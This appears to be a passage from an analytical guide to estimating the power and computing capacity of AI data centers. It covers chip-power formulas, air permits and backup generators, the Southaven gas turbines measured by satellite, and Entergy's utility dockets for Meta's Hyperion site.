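An error this large was obvious from the size of the building, but an error of 30 or 40% would have produced a believable estimate.

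### From chips to megawatts

If the number and type of chips are public, an analyst can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling. Epoch AI considers this method more trustworthy, but the information is harder to get. The formula is:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes a share of the power used by the CPUs, memory and networking in the same server. Multiplying it by an IT overhead factor accounts for equipment outside the servers, such as network switches and management computers. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.14, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for GB200 systems. For example, a GPU in a GB200 rack has a server power of 1,833 watts, which gives about 2,090 watts of IT power.

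This method is essential for Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana because the cooling model doesn't cover its buildings. Amazon reported roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips there in October 2025. At Epoch AI's figure of about 871 watts per chip, IT power would be about 436 MW. That is close to the 398 MW Epoch AI listed for the seven finished buildings, but the comparison is a weak test because Epoch AI took the 871 watts from its own data center estimates.

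### From megawatts to chips

Usually the calculation has to go the other way, from an estimate of IT power to an unknown number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications. Server overhead is the ratio of a server's total power to the power of its AI chips, which Epoch AI calculates as 1.53 for the GB200 NVL72. Multiplying a chip power of about 1,200 watts by 1.53 and by the other overhead, 1.14, again gives about 2,090 watts. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses the product of the two overheads, 1.74, as a single factor.

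For a site with 100 MW of IT power and GB200 systems, the calculation is:

100,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W = about 47,800 GPUs

47,800 GPUs × 2.53 H100e = about 121,000 H100e

The 2.53 conversion factor comes from the chips' data sheets: each GPU in a GB200 system can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for the H100. The 47,800 GPUs would fill about 660 racks. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility would need 140 MW. If the 100 MW were facility power rather than IT power, the site would have only about 34,200 GPUs, or 86,500 H100e.

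The IT overhead is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of 1.00 to 1.35, which for the 100 MW site means 40,400 to 54,600 GPUs. The type of chip matters more:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips at 100 MW | H100e at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 68,800 | 68,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 871 W | 0.66 | 115,000 | 75,400 |
| Nvidia GPU in a GB200 system | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 47,800 | 121,000 |

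An analyst who mistook a site full of H100s for one full of GB200 systems would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 1.76, even if they knew its power exactly. This error is larger than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI reports for most of its power estimates.

To choose the chip type, Epoch AI uses its estimates of which company owns which chips and assumes that a chip goes into use one quarter after it is sold. For a Google data center that opens in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. For a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. Some of the ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's own analysis of data centers, including its figures for xAI's chips and, in part, those for Amazon's. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on the data center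 estimates.

### Equal megawatts, unequal computing

In the summer of 2026, Colossus 2 had only 4% more power than New Carlisle but 62% more computing capacity. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e from mid-June, and New Carlisle at 910 MW and 686,000 H100e. The gap in computing capacity is mainly due to the chips. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300, which give it about 1,175 H100e per megawatt, while New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips give it 754.

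New Carlisle then grew to 1,037 MW in October, making it the largest site by power in Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November. It still had 26% less computing capacity than Colossus 2, at 818,000 H100e. The two buildings behind this increase added about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, far more than the rest of the site. Epoch AI projects roughly the same ratio for later buildings with Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips, although it currently lists only Trainium2 for the site. It may have assumed that the two buildings contain some newer chips, so the site's total capacity is less certain than it looks.

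A single campus can show an even larger gap. Epoch AI estimates the same 79 MW for each of Google's five existing and projected buildings in Omaha, but their computing capacity differs enormously:

| Omaha building | Opening date | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
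| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 |

The last building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. The projections for 2028 must assume chips much more efficient than Google's TPU v7. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* work out to about 1,400 H100e per megawatt for the v7 chips at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, compared with more than 5,000 for Omaha's fifth building. A forecast of computing capacity two years ahead therefore depends on expected chip efficiency as well as the construction schedule.

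H100e also leaves out some differences between chips, including memory. Epoch AI counts Colossus 2's 110,000 GB200 processors as 278,000 H100e, and its 110,000 GB300 processors as the same number. The GB300's server power per GPU is 6% higher, so the newer system looks slightly less efficient on this measure.

### Settling on one figure for Abilene

Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at Stargate Abilene. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. The highest, 190 MW, was 37% above the lowest, 139 MW. After comparing them, Epoch AI chose 147 MW, below the midpoint of about 165 MW, because it judged that value the most trustworthy and consistent.

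Figures from Oracle and Crusoe, the site's developer, show why a value near the bottom of the range is reasonable. The calculations below use a peak PUE of 1.4 when they start from IT power, and they may not be the same as Epoch AI's six calculations.

| Starting point | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's plan for a 1.2 GW campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building, from Crusoe | 50,000 × 2,090 W × 1.4 | 146 MW |
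| 618 MW of IT power in six buildings, from Oracle | 618 MW ÷ 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* uses the GPU figure to estimate the site's computing capacity. The chip count gives almost exactly the chosen value. With 50,400 GPUs (700 full racks), each building would need 105 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power. This GPU count matches Epoch AI's later chip counts.

The three results agree closely, but they are not independent. Crusoe built the site for Oracle, so both companies probably work from the same design, and two of the results share the assumption of 1.4. An estimate from the cooling units would better test the companies' figures because it doesn't rely on their statements.

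On 28 October 2026, after Oracle reported the 618 MW to investors, Epoch AI cut its projection of the site's IT power from 843 to 824 MW, or from 105 to 103 MW per building. If facility power is still 147 MW per building, the peak PUE rises from 1.4 to 1.43. The change is far smaller than the spread between the six estimates.

The difference between IT and facility power also affected the site's estimated timeline. In April 2026, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating in Abilene. Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats this as IT power, equal to about 300 MW of facility power, which fits two buildings. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimated opening of the next two buildings from 1 April to late May. If the 200 MW had been facility power, it would have covered only one building and about a third of another.

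## Air permits, turbines and emissions

Companies that build in the United States generally have to tell public agencies what equipment they plan to install, so permits provide evidence before there are cooling units to count. Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources on a data center's future and uses them to check estimates based on images.

### The records and who holds them

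| Record | Usual holder | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit and application | State environmental agency | Number, type and rating of generators and turbines, emission limits, sometimes blueprints and the number of planned buildings |
| Construction stormwater permit | State environmental agency | Location, area of disturbed land, approximate start of work |
| Water withdrawal and wastewater permits | State water or environmental agency | Wells, volumes of water, discharges |
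| Building permit | City or county | Address, size of the building, contractor |
| Tax abatement agreement | City, county or other local authority | Legal owner, promised investment, deadlines |
| Environmental impact report | State or federal agency, where the law requires a report | Site layout and expected use of power and water |

The air permit is usually the most useful record for estimating power, because nearly every data center has diesel generators that emit pollutants when they run. Some air permits also list cooling towers, as Nebraska's did for Google's Omaha site. Water permits are less useful because a large site with dry coolers may need little water. Tax agreements can fill gaps in the other records. Epoch AI used one for Goodnight, a data center Crusoe is developing in Texas.

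Permit processing times help forecast when construction can start. According to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Environmental Regulations Associated with Data Center Activities 2025* (2025), most air construction permits take three to six months from a complete application. Large sources need a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit, which takes five to eight months. A company needs the air permit before it starts construction, so a new application usually means that legal construction is at least three months away. The stormwater permit, required for sites of five acres (two hectares) or more, takes only 30 to 60 days and is a sign that earthworks are near.

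Suppliers' permits can also reveal sites. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Permit Activity Search*, a public list of recent applications and decisions, lists Amazon Data Services in October 2026 with "Project Atlas JAN 200 Phase II" in Ridgeland. In November, two concrete companies renewed permits for plants named after Amazon Web Services (AWS), one in Ridgeland and one in Canton. The renewals suggest that the builders still expected to pour concrete there, although a company may renew a permit just to keep it.

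### Estimating peak power from backup generators

If the backup generators can carry the whole site, their combined output is an estimate of peak facility power:

facility power ≈ (number of generators − spares) × electrical rating

A February 2023 permit from the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2023) lists seven emergency diesel generators of 2,725 kilowatts each, or 19.1 MW in total. In a data center, that capacity would support 13.6 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 15.9 MW at 1.2. If one generator were a spare, those figures would fall to 11.7 and 13.6 MW.

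The 2023 permit gives each engine's power as 3,988 horsepower, or 2,974 kilowatts. That is 9% more than the generator's electrical output, which is the figure an analyst needs. The permit also covers only new equipment, numbered EG-74 to EG-80, so the facility probably has dozens of other generators under earlier permits. If all 80 exist and have the same rating, they could supply 218 MW, and an analyst who found only this permit would miss more than 90% of that.

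Other permits are less precise. A draft permit from the Alabama Department of Environmental Management (2025) for the Dotier Data Center in Montgomery describes an emergency engine only as larger than 2,237 kilowatts (3,000 horsepower). That figure is a minimum for engine power, so the analyst would need the application or the engine's model number to do the calculation.

The method underestimates a site's power when the generators don't cover the whole site. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers, possibly because developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, while hospitals and banks need their systems to keep running during an outage. If a 500 MW site had generators for only 100 MW, the formula would give a fifth of the true figure. Backup capacity is therefore best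 treated as a lower bound on peak power at the largest sites, which matter most to forecasts of training runs.

A permit for a whole campus overstates its current capacity while only one building is finished, and it can understate capacity later if the owner adds a building under a separate permit. Epoch AI therefore checks permits against satellite images, which show what the owner has installed. The permit gives exact ratings, though some of the equipment it lists may never arrive. Multiplying the number of generators in the image by the rating in the permit gives an estimate of installed generator capacity.

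### The gas turbines at Southaven

Much of the power for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, comes from gas turbines about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. An analyst who looked only at Tennessee's permits would miss the turbines.

The company began installing trailer-mounted turbines there in August 2025 without air permits. In a letter of 29 July 2025, Mississippi's regulator had accepted that turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" if they stayed on their trailers and remained on the site for no more than twelve months. On 11 March 2026, the state approved a PSD permit for 41 permanent turbines, but supply problems delayed those turbines and the company brought in more temporary ones.

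The exemption left the public without a reliable count. The company said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, described emails between regulators and the company's representatives, obtained by Reuters, that put the number at 59. The full list came out on 30 July in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with SpaceXAI's subsidiary MZX Tech. Its appendix gives the model, pollution controls, capacity, arrival date and retirement date of each of 69 temporary turbines. Adding up the entries gives the plant's growth:

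| Date | Turbines on site | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Expected output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 18 | 405 | 364 |
| 31 December 2025 | 26 | 559 | 492 |
| 31 January 2026 | 27 | 576 | 505 |
| 31 March 2026 | 34 | 786 | 715 |
| 30 April 2026 | 43 | 1,041 | 970 |
| 31 May 2026 | 58 | 1,461 | 1,387 |
| 30 June 2026 | 60 | 1,506 | 1,432 |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,776 | 1,702 |

Nameplate capacity is the manufacturer's rating. Expected output is lower for some models and assumes a temperature of 15 °C, so the plant would produce less on a hot Memphis afternoon. Even so, after allowing for overhead and spare turbines, the June total is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that month that the equipment could support about 900 MW of IT power.

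The list also shows that the company's count of 27 was right for January and that the expansion began in late March. The 59 in the emails was close to the June total, but the number had reached 67 by 14 July, when Stanciuc's article appeared. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) later reported that the company had installed 59 turbines in July, but it added nine that month.

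The retirement dates make it possible to project the plant's capacity. Eleven turbines had to shut down between 18 and 28 August 2026, and Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reported on 31 August that the company said it had shut down 11. This is the company's own claim, but the order also requires it to report shutdowns to the regulator every two weeks. Another 16 turbines must stop by the end of December, which would leave 42 with an expected output of 1,197 MW. The last of those must stop by 14 July 2027.

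The permanent plant should replace the unpermitted turbines. Morales (2026) puts its capacity at 1.2 GW in *SpaceXAI says it will remove all 69 of its unpermitted turbine power*. By November 2026 the company had installed eight permitted turbines built from converted jet engines, with a capacity of up to 50 MW each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. If all eight run and the company meets its retirement schedule, the site will have up to about 1,600 MW at the end of the year, slightly less than in July.

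### Measuring the plant's emissions from space

A list of turbines gives the capacity on the site, but it doesn't show how many are running. Emissions can help, because a turbine produces nitrogen oxides (NOx) only while it burns fuel. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Southaven plant's emissions with TEMPO, a NASA instrument on a geostationary satellite. Every hour, TEMPO measures nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), one of the two gases that make up NOx, over the contiguous United States. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so the instrument can't distinguish one turbine from another.

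They first compared average NO₂ levels from April to July 2025, before the plant operated, with the same months of 2026. In 2025 the highest level was over Memphis, northeast of the site. In 2026 it was immediately north of the plant and 66% higher, and the average within 10 km had risen by half. A Tennessee Valley Authority gas plant is about 1.5 km away, but its monitors recorded only about 20 kg of NOx an hour in both periods. Average wind speed had fallen by about 15%, too little to explain the increase.

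The researchers needed a clear image of the plume to estimate the emission rate. A single hourly image is too noisy, and an ordinary average blurs the plume because the wind keeps changing direction. They therefore rotated every cloud-free image so that the wind always blew the same way, which lined up the plumes, then averaged two weeks of images to reduce random noise. They left out hours with wind below 3 metres a second and subtracted the pattern of city pollution from before the turbines arrived.

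At a series of distances downwind, they added up the NO₂ across the width of the plume and converted it into an emission rate:

NOx per second = NO₂ per metre of plume × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for nitric oxide, which TEMPO doesn't measure. The estimates are too low close to the plant, where much of the nitric oxide has not yet turned into NO₂, and far away, where the NOx has turned into nitric acid. The final figure is therefore the average of only the highest fifth of the estimates along the plume. Using the highest 10% or 30% instead changed it by less than 1%.

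The researchers then tested the method on seven US power plants with monitors in their smokestacks. The satellite estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78 (1.44 to 1.89 across plants), so the researchers multiplied their Southaven estimates by 1.78, which raised the average from 489 to 870 kg an hour. Calibrating against monitors is a strength of the study, but the seven plants were in remote areas and needed a different method for subtracting the background. The study therefore assumes that the same correction holds beside a large city.

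Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg an hour (± figures are one standard deviation). Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour after February 2026 and peaked at about 1,250 ± 235 kg an hour in August. Most of the uncertainty in the average comes from variation between two-week periods (150 kg an hour), and the rest from calibration (68 kg an hour).

The average is about 19 times the 47 kg an hour that the March permit would allow from all 41 permanent turbines, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 26 times. Without the calibration, it would still be about 10 times that level. The main reason for the gap is that only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the NOx from the exhaust. The other 55 relied on water to limit NOx.

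The ratio alone doesn't prove a violation, because the company had not yet built most of the turbines the permit covered. Mississippi's order states that running the temporary turbines without permits broke no state rule. On 30 October 2026, a federal judge rejected that reading of the law and allowed a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP to continue. The regulator, which is not a party to the case, replied that the ruling doesn't bind it.

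The permit's emission limits also suggest the mix of permanent turbines. It sets hourly limits of 0.66, 1.38 and 1.70 kg for three models. Assuming 17, 16 and 8 turbines of these models respectively, the total is 46.9 kg, exactly the figure Gauld and colleagues calculated. The last group also matches the eight converted jet engines. This breakdown is an inference from the arithmetic.

### From emissions to operation and chips

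The measurements are evidence that the company was burning a lot of gas at Southaven by December 2025 and far more by August 2026. Gauld and colleagues think emissions lagged behind the turbines' arrival because the company ran only part of the fleet at first.

The evidence for the earliest months is weak, however. At the end of August 2025, the site had 290 MW of turbines without catalytic reduction. At the study's average rate of 0.93 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, they would have emitted about 270 kg an hour at full power. The two-week estimates for the calibration plants were typically off by 213 kg an hour, so TEMPO could have missed a plume of that size. The absence of a plume that autumn therefore doesn't prove that the turbines were idle.

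Emissions also don't translate directly into megawatts:

NOx per hour = electricity generated per hour × NOx per kilowatt-hour

The satellite measures only emissions. The study's rate of 0.93 grams is those emissions divided by the full nameplate capacity of the turbines without catalytic reduction. If those turbines ran at half power on average, the true rate would be 1.86 grams. To estimate the electricity generated, an analyst would need an independent emission rate for each turbine model, and these rates vary with load.

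Estimating the number of chips from emissions would be harder still. Grid electricity adds nothing to the plume, and some of the plant's output goes to cooling. Even an analyst who knew the exact IT power would need to know the type of chip. The plume also looks the same whether the chips are training a model or serving users.

The method would also stop detecting the site as its pollution controls improve. The complete 1.2 GW permanent plant would emit 47 kg of NOx an hour, too little for this analysis to detect. NOx could fall sharply as temporary turbines shut down, even while the computing load grows. TEMPO is useful for finding large plants with weak controls and for showing when they are running, but a faint signal is weak evidence of a plant's size.

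### Missing records

Southaven is well documented partly because of lawsuits and records requests. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, obtained emails about the state's handling of the PSD permit. According to the Tri-State Defender (2026), a state official wrote on 22 December 2025 that his superiors wanted the draft permit open to the public by 15 January. A later email from the US Environmental Protection Agency mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized". The public comment period opened on 16 January, and approval took about seven months, which is within the state's usual range. Outsiders rarely see such emails without a records request, which takes time.

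Companies sometimes build before they have a permit. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that an inspection on 16 July 2026 found work under way on about 30 acres without the required permits. At the planned MACROHARDRR data center site, work appeared to have begun around the start of the year, and the last stormwater permit had expired in 2023. SpaceXAI told investors that fines could reach $6.1 million. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that would be 244 days of violations, possibly spread over two sites. An analyst who dated the start of construction from the permit application would have been months late, but satellite images could have shown the cleared land.

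Subsidiaries and project names make records hard to find. In early 2026, the state's file for the turbine site in the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *enSearch Online* listed MZX Tech and a series of earlier names going back to 2000, but not xAI. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) provides one link between the companies, giving the same address in Palo Alto, California, for both. MZX Tech applied on 26 October 2026 for a stormwater permit in Southaven for "Project Mitchell". *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported on 5 November that Elon Musk had announced two more data centers there the previous week. Project Mitchell could be one of them, but the log entry for the application doesn't describe what the company plans to build.

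Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements while negotiating over land, tax breaks and utilities, so council documents may identify the company only by a code name or a shell company. The project still needs an air permit, so an analyst may know the number of generators before knowing who will use the building.

Companies can ask agencies to redact trade secrets from air permit applications. The federal Clean Air Act excludes emission data from that protection, so a redacted application may still list the number and size of the engines even if the floor plans are blacked out.

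In many places, the authorities don't publish permits at all. How much they publish varies between local governments in the United States and even more between countries. Epoch AI says it can't predict a data center's development as far ahead without regulatory documents, particularly before construction begins. Until land clearing appears in satellite images, an analyst may have only the company's announcements as evidence.

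## Utility filings and grid connection requests

Most large data centers depend on the public grid from the start, and according to Epoch AI, even those that generate their own power from gas almost always connect to it eventually. Utilities have to plan lines, substations and sometimes whole power plants for these sites years in advance, so their records can show a site's size and schedule before there is anything to photograph. Requesting power costs far less than building a data center, though, so many of the projects in these records will never be built.

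### How a large site gets power

In the United States, a developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. Engineers then study whether the existing grid can carry the load and what the utility would have to add. The developer signs a contract, construction follows, and the utility switches on the supply, a step called energization. Power use usually grows in stages as the data halls fill up.

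| Stage | What happens | Documents an outsider may find |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Developer asks for power by a certain date | Total size of the queue, utility's load forecast |
| Study | Engineers work out which lines, substations and plants the site needs | Transmission plans, summaries of grid studies |
| Contract | Customer commits to payments, utility commits to a supply | Utility commission docket, special contract or standard tariff |
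| Construction | Utility builds, often partly at the customer's expense | Progress reports, air permits |
| Energization | Supply starts and the load grows | Rate cases, later load forecasts |

An interconnection queue is the list of requests waiting for a grid connection. Grid operators publish detailed lists of the power plants waiting to connect, but utilities usually give only totals for large customers and keep their names confidential.

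A docket is the file of everything submitted in one case before a state's utility commission, which regulates electricity prices and in many states must approve new power plants. It is usually the most informative source on a single site, because the utility has to justify its spending and opponents can question it. A later rate case, in which the utility asks to change its prices, shows what it has spent.

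Load forecasts can help when a request is secret. If a utility's forecast jumps from one year to the next and the utility has only one large new customer, the increase is an estimate of that customer's demand. Epoch AI also uses the new loads that the grid operator MISO reported in 2024, many of which are large data centers.

### The docket for Meta's Hyperion site

On 30 October 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants and new transmission equipment for a single customer. According to Power Magazine, Entergy blacked out the customer's name in the public filing. The customer was Meta, acting through its subsidiary Laidley LLC, and the site in Richland Parish is now known as Hyperion.

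Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) describes the case. Commission staff and outside parties, including Walmart, the Sierra Club and consumer groups, sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information in 66 sets. Entergy settled with the staff and three of the outside parties on 11 July 2025, and a three-day hearing followed. The commissioners approved the plan on 20 August, less than ten months after the application.

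Even so, much of the evidence is secret. In *Direct Testimony*, Kunkel (2025) analysed the plan on behalf of two groups that opposed it. She had seen confidential documents, so the redactions in the public version show fairly precisely what information outsiders lack.

| Subject | Public | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Load | One customer, a data center | Megawatts, share of Entergy's total load, comparison with its largest existing customer |
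| Gas plants | Three, with 2,262 MW in total and an original estimate of $3.2 billion | Capital cost of each plant in the customer contract |
| Schedule | Two plants in December 2028, one in December 2029 | |
| Transmission | Lines, voltages and substations; nearly $550 million for one group of upgrades | Cost of the equipment that Meta pays for directly |
| Contract | 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years | Some of the payment terms |

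The figure an analyst most wants, the site's megawatts, is missing. The simplest substitute is to assume that the data center needs exactly as much power as the three plants can produce. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE for hyperscalers, that gives:

2,262 MW ÷ 1.2 = 1,885 MW of IT power

A peak PUE of 1.4 gives 1,616 MW. Epoch AI's projection of 1,632 MW for early 2028 lies within this range, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the settlement treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers and does not specify how much capacity Entergy will buy from others to serve Meta.

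The load also changed during the case. According to Kunkel, Entergy and Meta were renegotiating their contract by April 2025 because Meta had decided to increase the load by an amount that the public version leaves out. The commission approved three plants of 754 MW each, the same 2,262 MW total as in the original application, so an analyst who relied on the size of the plants would have missed the increase.

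### What the docket shows about the schedule

The plants' completion dates can differ from the data center's opening date. S&P Global reports that Entergy expected the generation and transmission to take three to four years to build. The first two plants are due in December 2028, but Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will open early that year. If both dates hold, the site will need power from elsewhere for most of 2028.

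The transmission equipment is a better guide because the site can't take its full load from the grid without it, and an analyst can look for it in satellite images. Entergy Louisiana's motion lists temporary facilities to supply power for construction and commissioning, six substations on Meta's land, eight 230-kilovolt lines to feed them, and two 500-kilovolt lines of about 30 miles (48 km) each.

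Another case supports the idea that Meta's demand will arrive before the plants. Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility's plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost* describes Entergy's attempt to buy a 1.26 GW gas plant in Texas. Entergy publicly attributed the purchase to growth unrelated to data centers, but testimony gathered by the commission traced the near-term need mainly to Meta's load. Entergy dropped the $1.8 billion plan after objections to its cost, though it intends to try again. Filings without a data center in the title can therefore still contain evidence about one.

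The settlement also requires a progress report every three months, starting nine months after the commission's order. The order is dated 29 August 2025, so the first report was due at the end of May 2026. Entergy must notify the commission immediately if it determines that a plant will be late or over budget.

*Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) cites a November 2026 report that the cost of the third plant, Waterford 5, had risen by 63%. Entergy had also acquired only 41 of 320 tracts of land, presumably for a 60-mile (97 km) transmission line that the reports cover. If so, the missing land is a more useful warning of delay than the higher cost, because the line can't be finished without it, while a plant that goes over budget may still open on time.

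Outsiders will learn less once the data center is running. Entergy must report Meta's electricity use, peak demand and bills to the commission's staff each year, but the settlement keeps these reports confidential. The settlement does require public filings on power quality if the site's load disturbs the grid.

### Seven more plants

The second application is more than twice the size of the first. Biz New Orleans' *Data Center Boom Raises New Pollution Concerns* lists seven gas units totaling 5,278 MW, which would cost $12.9 billion and are due to enter service in 2030 and 2031. Four would be in Richland Parish and three in Pointe Coupee Parish. A Louisiana Public Service Commission meeting transcript (2026) names the customer as Evest, which plans a data center next to the first one.

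An analyst who searched only for "Meta" or "Laidley" could therefore miss the expansion. Ownership of the first site has also changed. According to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, a joint venture called Beignet Investor holds 80% of the site and Meta holds 20%.

The approved and proposed plants would total 7,540 MW. Straight Arrow News reports that Meta plans 5 GW of computing power, so an analyst who read the plants' capacity as IT power would overestimate the site's computing power by half. Cooling and other overhead would explain 1 GW of the difference at a peak PUE of 1.2, and the rest may be reserve capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Adding the deal's 4 GW of renewable energy to the gas plants would give more than 11 GW, over twice Meta's figure.

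Opponents tried to find out how much electricity the data center would really need. In July 2026, an administrative law judge ordered Meta, which is not a party to the case, to hand over evidence for its projected demand. WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) reports that the commissioners overturned the order on 12 August by three votes to one. Meta had argued that the information was unnecessary for the decision and could expose its proprietary technology. That may be true, but without the evidence outsiders cannot check the basis for more than 5 GW of new plants.

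The docket is still much better evidence than a queue entry. Entergy has told regulators that its agreements with Meta include advance payments, minimum monthly bills and financial guarantees, which would make it expensive for Meta to abandon the project. The commission voted 4–1 in April to fast-track the case (WBRZ, *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*, 2026), but it had not approved the plants by the start of December 2026. In *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, Hawkins (2026) reported on 2 December that opponents wanted a court to stop the vote scheduled for 16 December.

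### Why queues overstate construction

A developer who wants one data center may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it is offered first. Three requests for the same 500 MW project add 1,500 MW to the queues, and nobody can remove the duplicates from the totals because the names are confidential. Other requests are speculative. A landowner with a promise of power can sell the site for more, so it can be worth applying without a customer, chips or financing. Even serious developers have reason to ask for more than they need, because a second request might take years.

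The Texas queue stood at about 474 GW in 2026, with roughly 90% of it, or about 427 GW, for data centers. That is nearly ten times the facility power of all the AI data centers in the world, which is about 44 GW when the total in Epoch AI's database is scaled up to account for its estimated coverage. Governor Greg Abbott called a pause in August 2026, which makes the queue an even less reliable guide to opening dates, since applicants may be waiting for reasons unrelated to their own progress.

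A utility can test how serious the connection requests in its queue are by requiring applicants to commit money. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff that requires new large data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's queue reportedly fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW afterwards.

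The drop is good evidence that much of the original queue consisted of requests whose developers were unwilling to pay for the power. It doesn't show that 57% of the requests were fictitious, because some developers may have taken real projects to a state with easier terms. The remaining 13 GW isn't a forecast of construction, because a project with a financial commitment can still fail or shrink.

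A small fee is a much weaker filter. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the first grid study. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a 75 MW site would cost about $2.25 billion. The minimum fee is less than 0.005% of that. The law also requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, which is more useful, but a developer with a second request in Oklahoma would still be counted twice in a national total.

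### How much of the requested power arrives

The longest record of what happens to grid connection requests covers power plants, not data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 14% of the generating capacity that asked to connect to US grids from 2000 to 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. The share could be higher for data centers, since their owners often have far more money than wind farm developers, or lower, since a data center project is easier to move to another state than a wind farm, which needs a windy site.

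ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that earlier data-center projects had used 49.8% of the power they requested. In its 2025 load forecast, it reduced data centers' requested power to that share and moved the start dates of large loads back by 180 days. Under those assumptions, a request for 1,000 MW from 1 January 2027 becomes 498 MW at the end of June.

The 49.8% figure compares power used with power requested at sites that had already opened. It excludes cancelled projects, so it is not a completion rate. It also combines two effects, inflated requests and data centers that run below their capacity. An analyst estimating the number of chips should not apply it to a capacity estimate based on cooling equipment, because the owner has already paid for that equipment.

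Both adjustments come from averages and can be badly wrong for an individual site. Hyperion's load grew after Entergy filed its first application, so cutting the original request in half would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

### Power as a cause of delay

Power plants now take longer to build than the data centers they serve. A new gas plant can take up to five years because turbines are scarce, while most data centers take 18 to 30 months. The third plant for the Hyperion data center is due 52 months after the commission approved it.

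A data center opens only when the building, the chips and the power are all ready:

opening date = latest of (building, chips, power)

Satellite images are most informative about the building. If a hall will be finished in March 2028 but its substation won't be ready until December, a forecast based on the roof and the cooling units will be nine months too early. A utility may also finish the connection first, if the owner has delayed the data center for other reasons.

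Operators can shorten the wait for power by buying it from existing plants or installing their own generators, so utilities are competing for old plants such as the one Entergy tried to buy. A late substation or transmission line is a stronger reason to move a forecast back than a late power plant, because generation elsewhere on the grid cannot replace it.

### What behind-the-meter power hides

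A data center that generates its own electricity doesn't have to request it from a utility, so even a large one may not appear in a grid connection queue, load forecast or commission docket. An analyst who tracked only grid requests would have underestimated Colossus 2, which gets much of its power from turbines in Southaven.

Many sites combine grid power with on-site generation. If a data center needs 1,000 MW and has 400 MW of turbines on site, its owner may ask the utility for only 600 MW. The request then understates the site's power demand by 40%, and analysts have to use air permits to find the other 400 MW. If the owner later replaces the turbines with grid power, a new request for 400 MW will look like an expansion even though no new chips have arrived.

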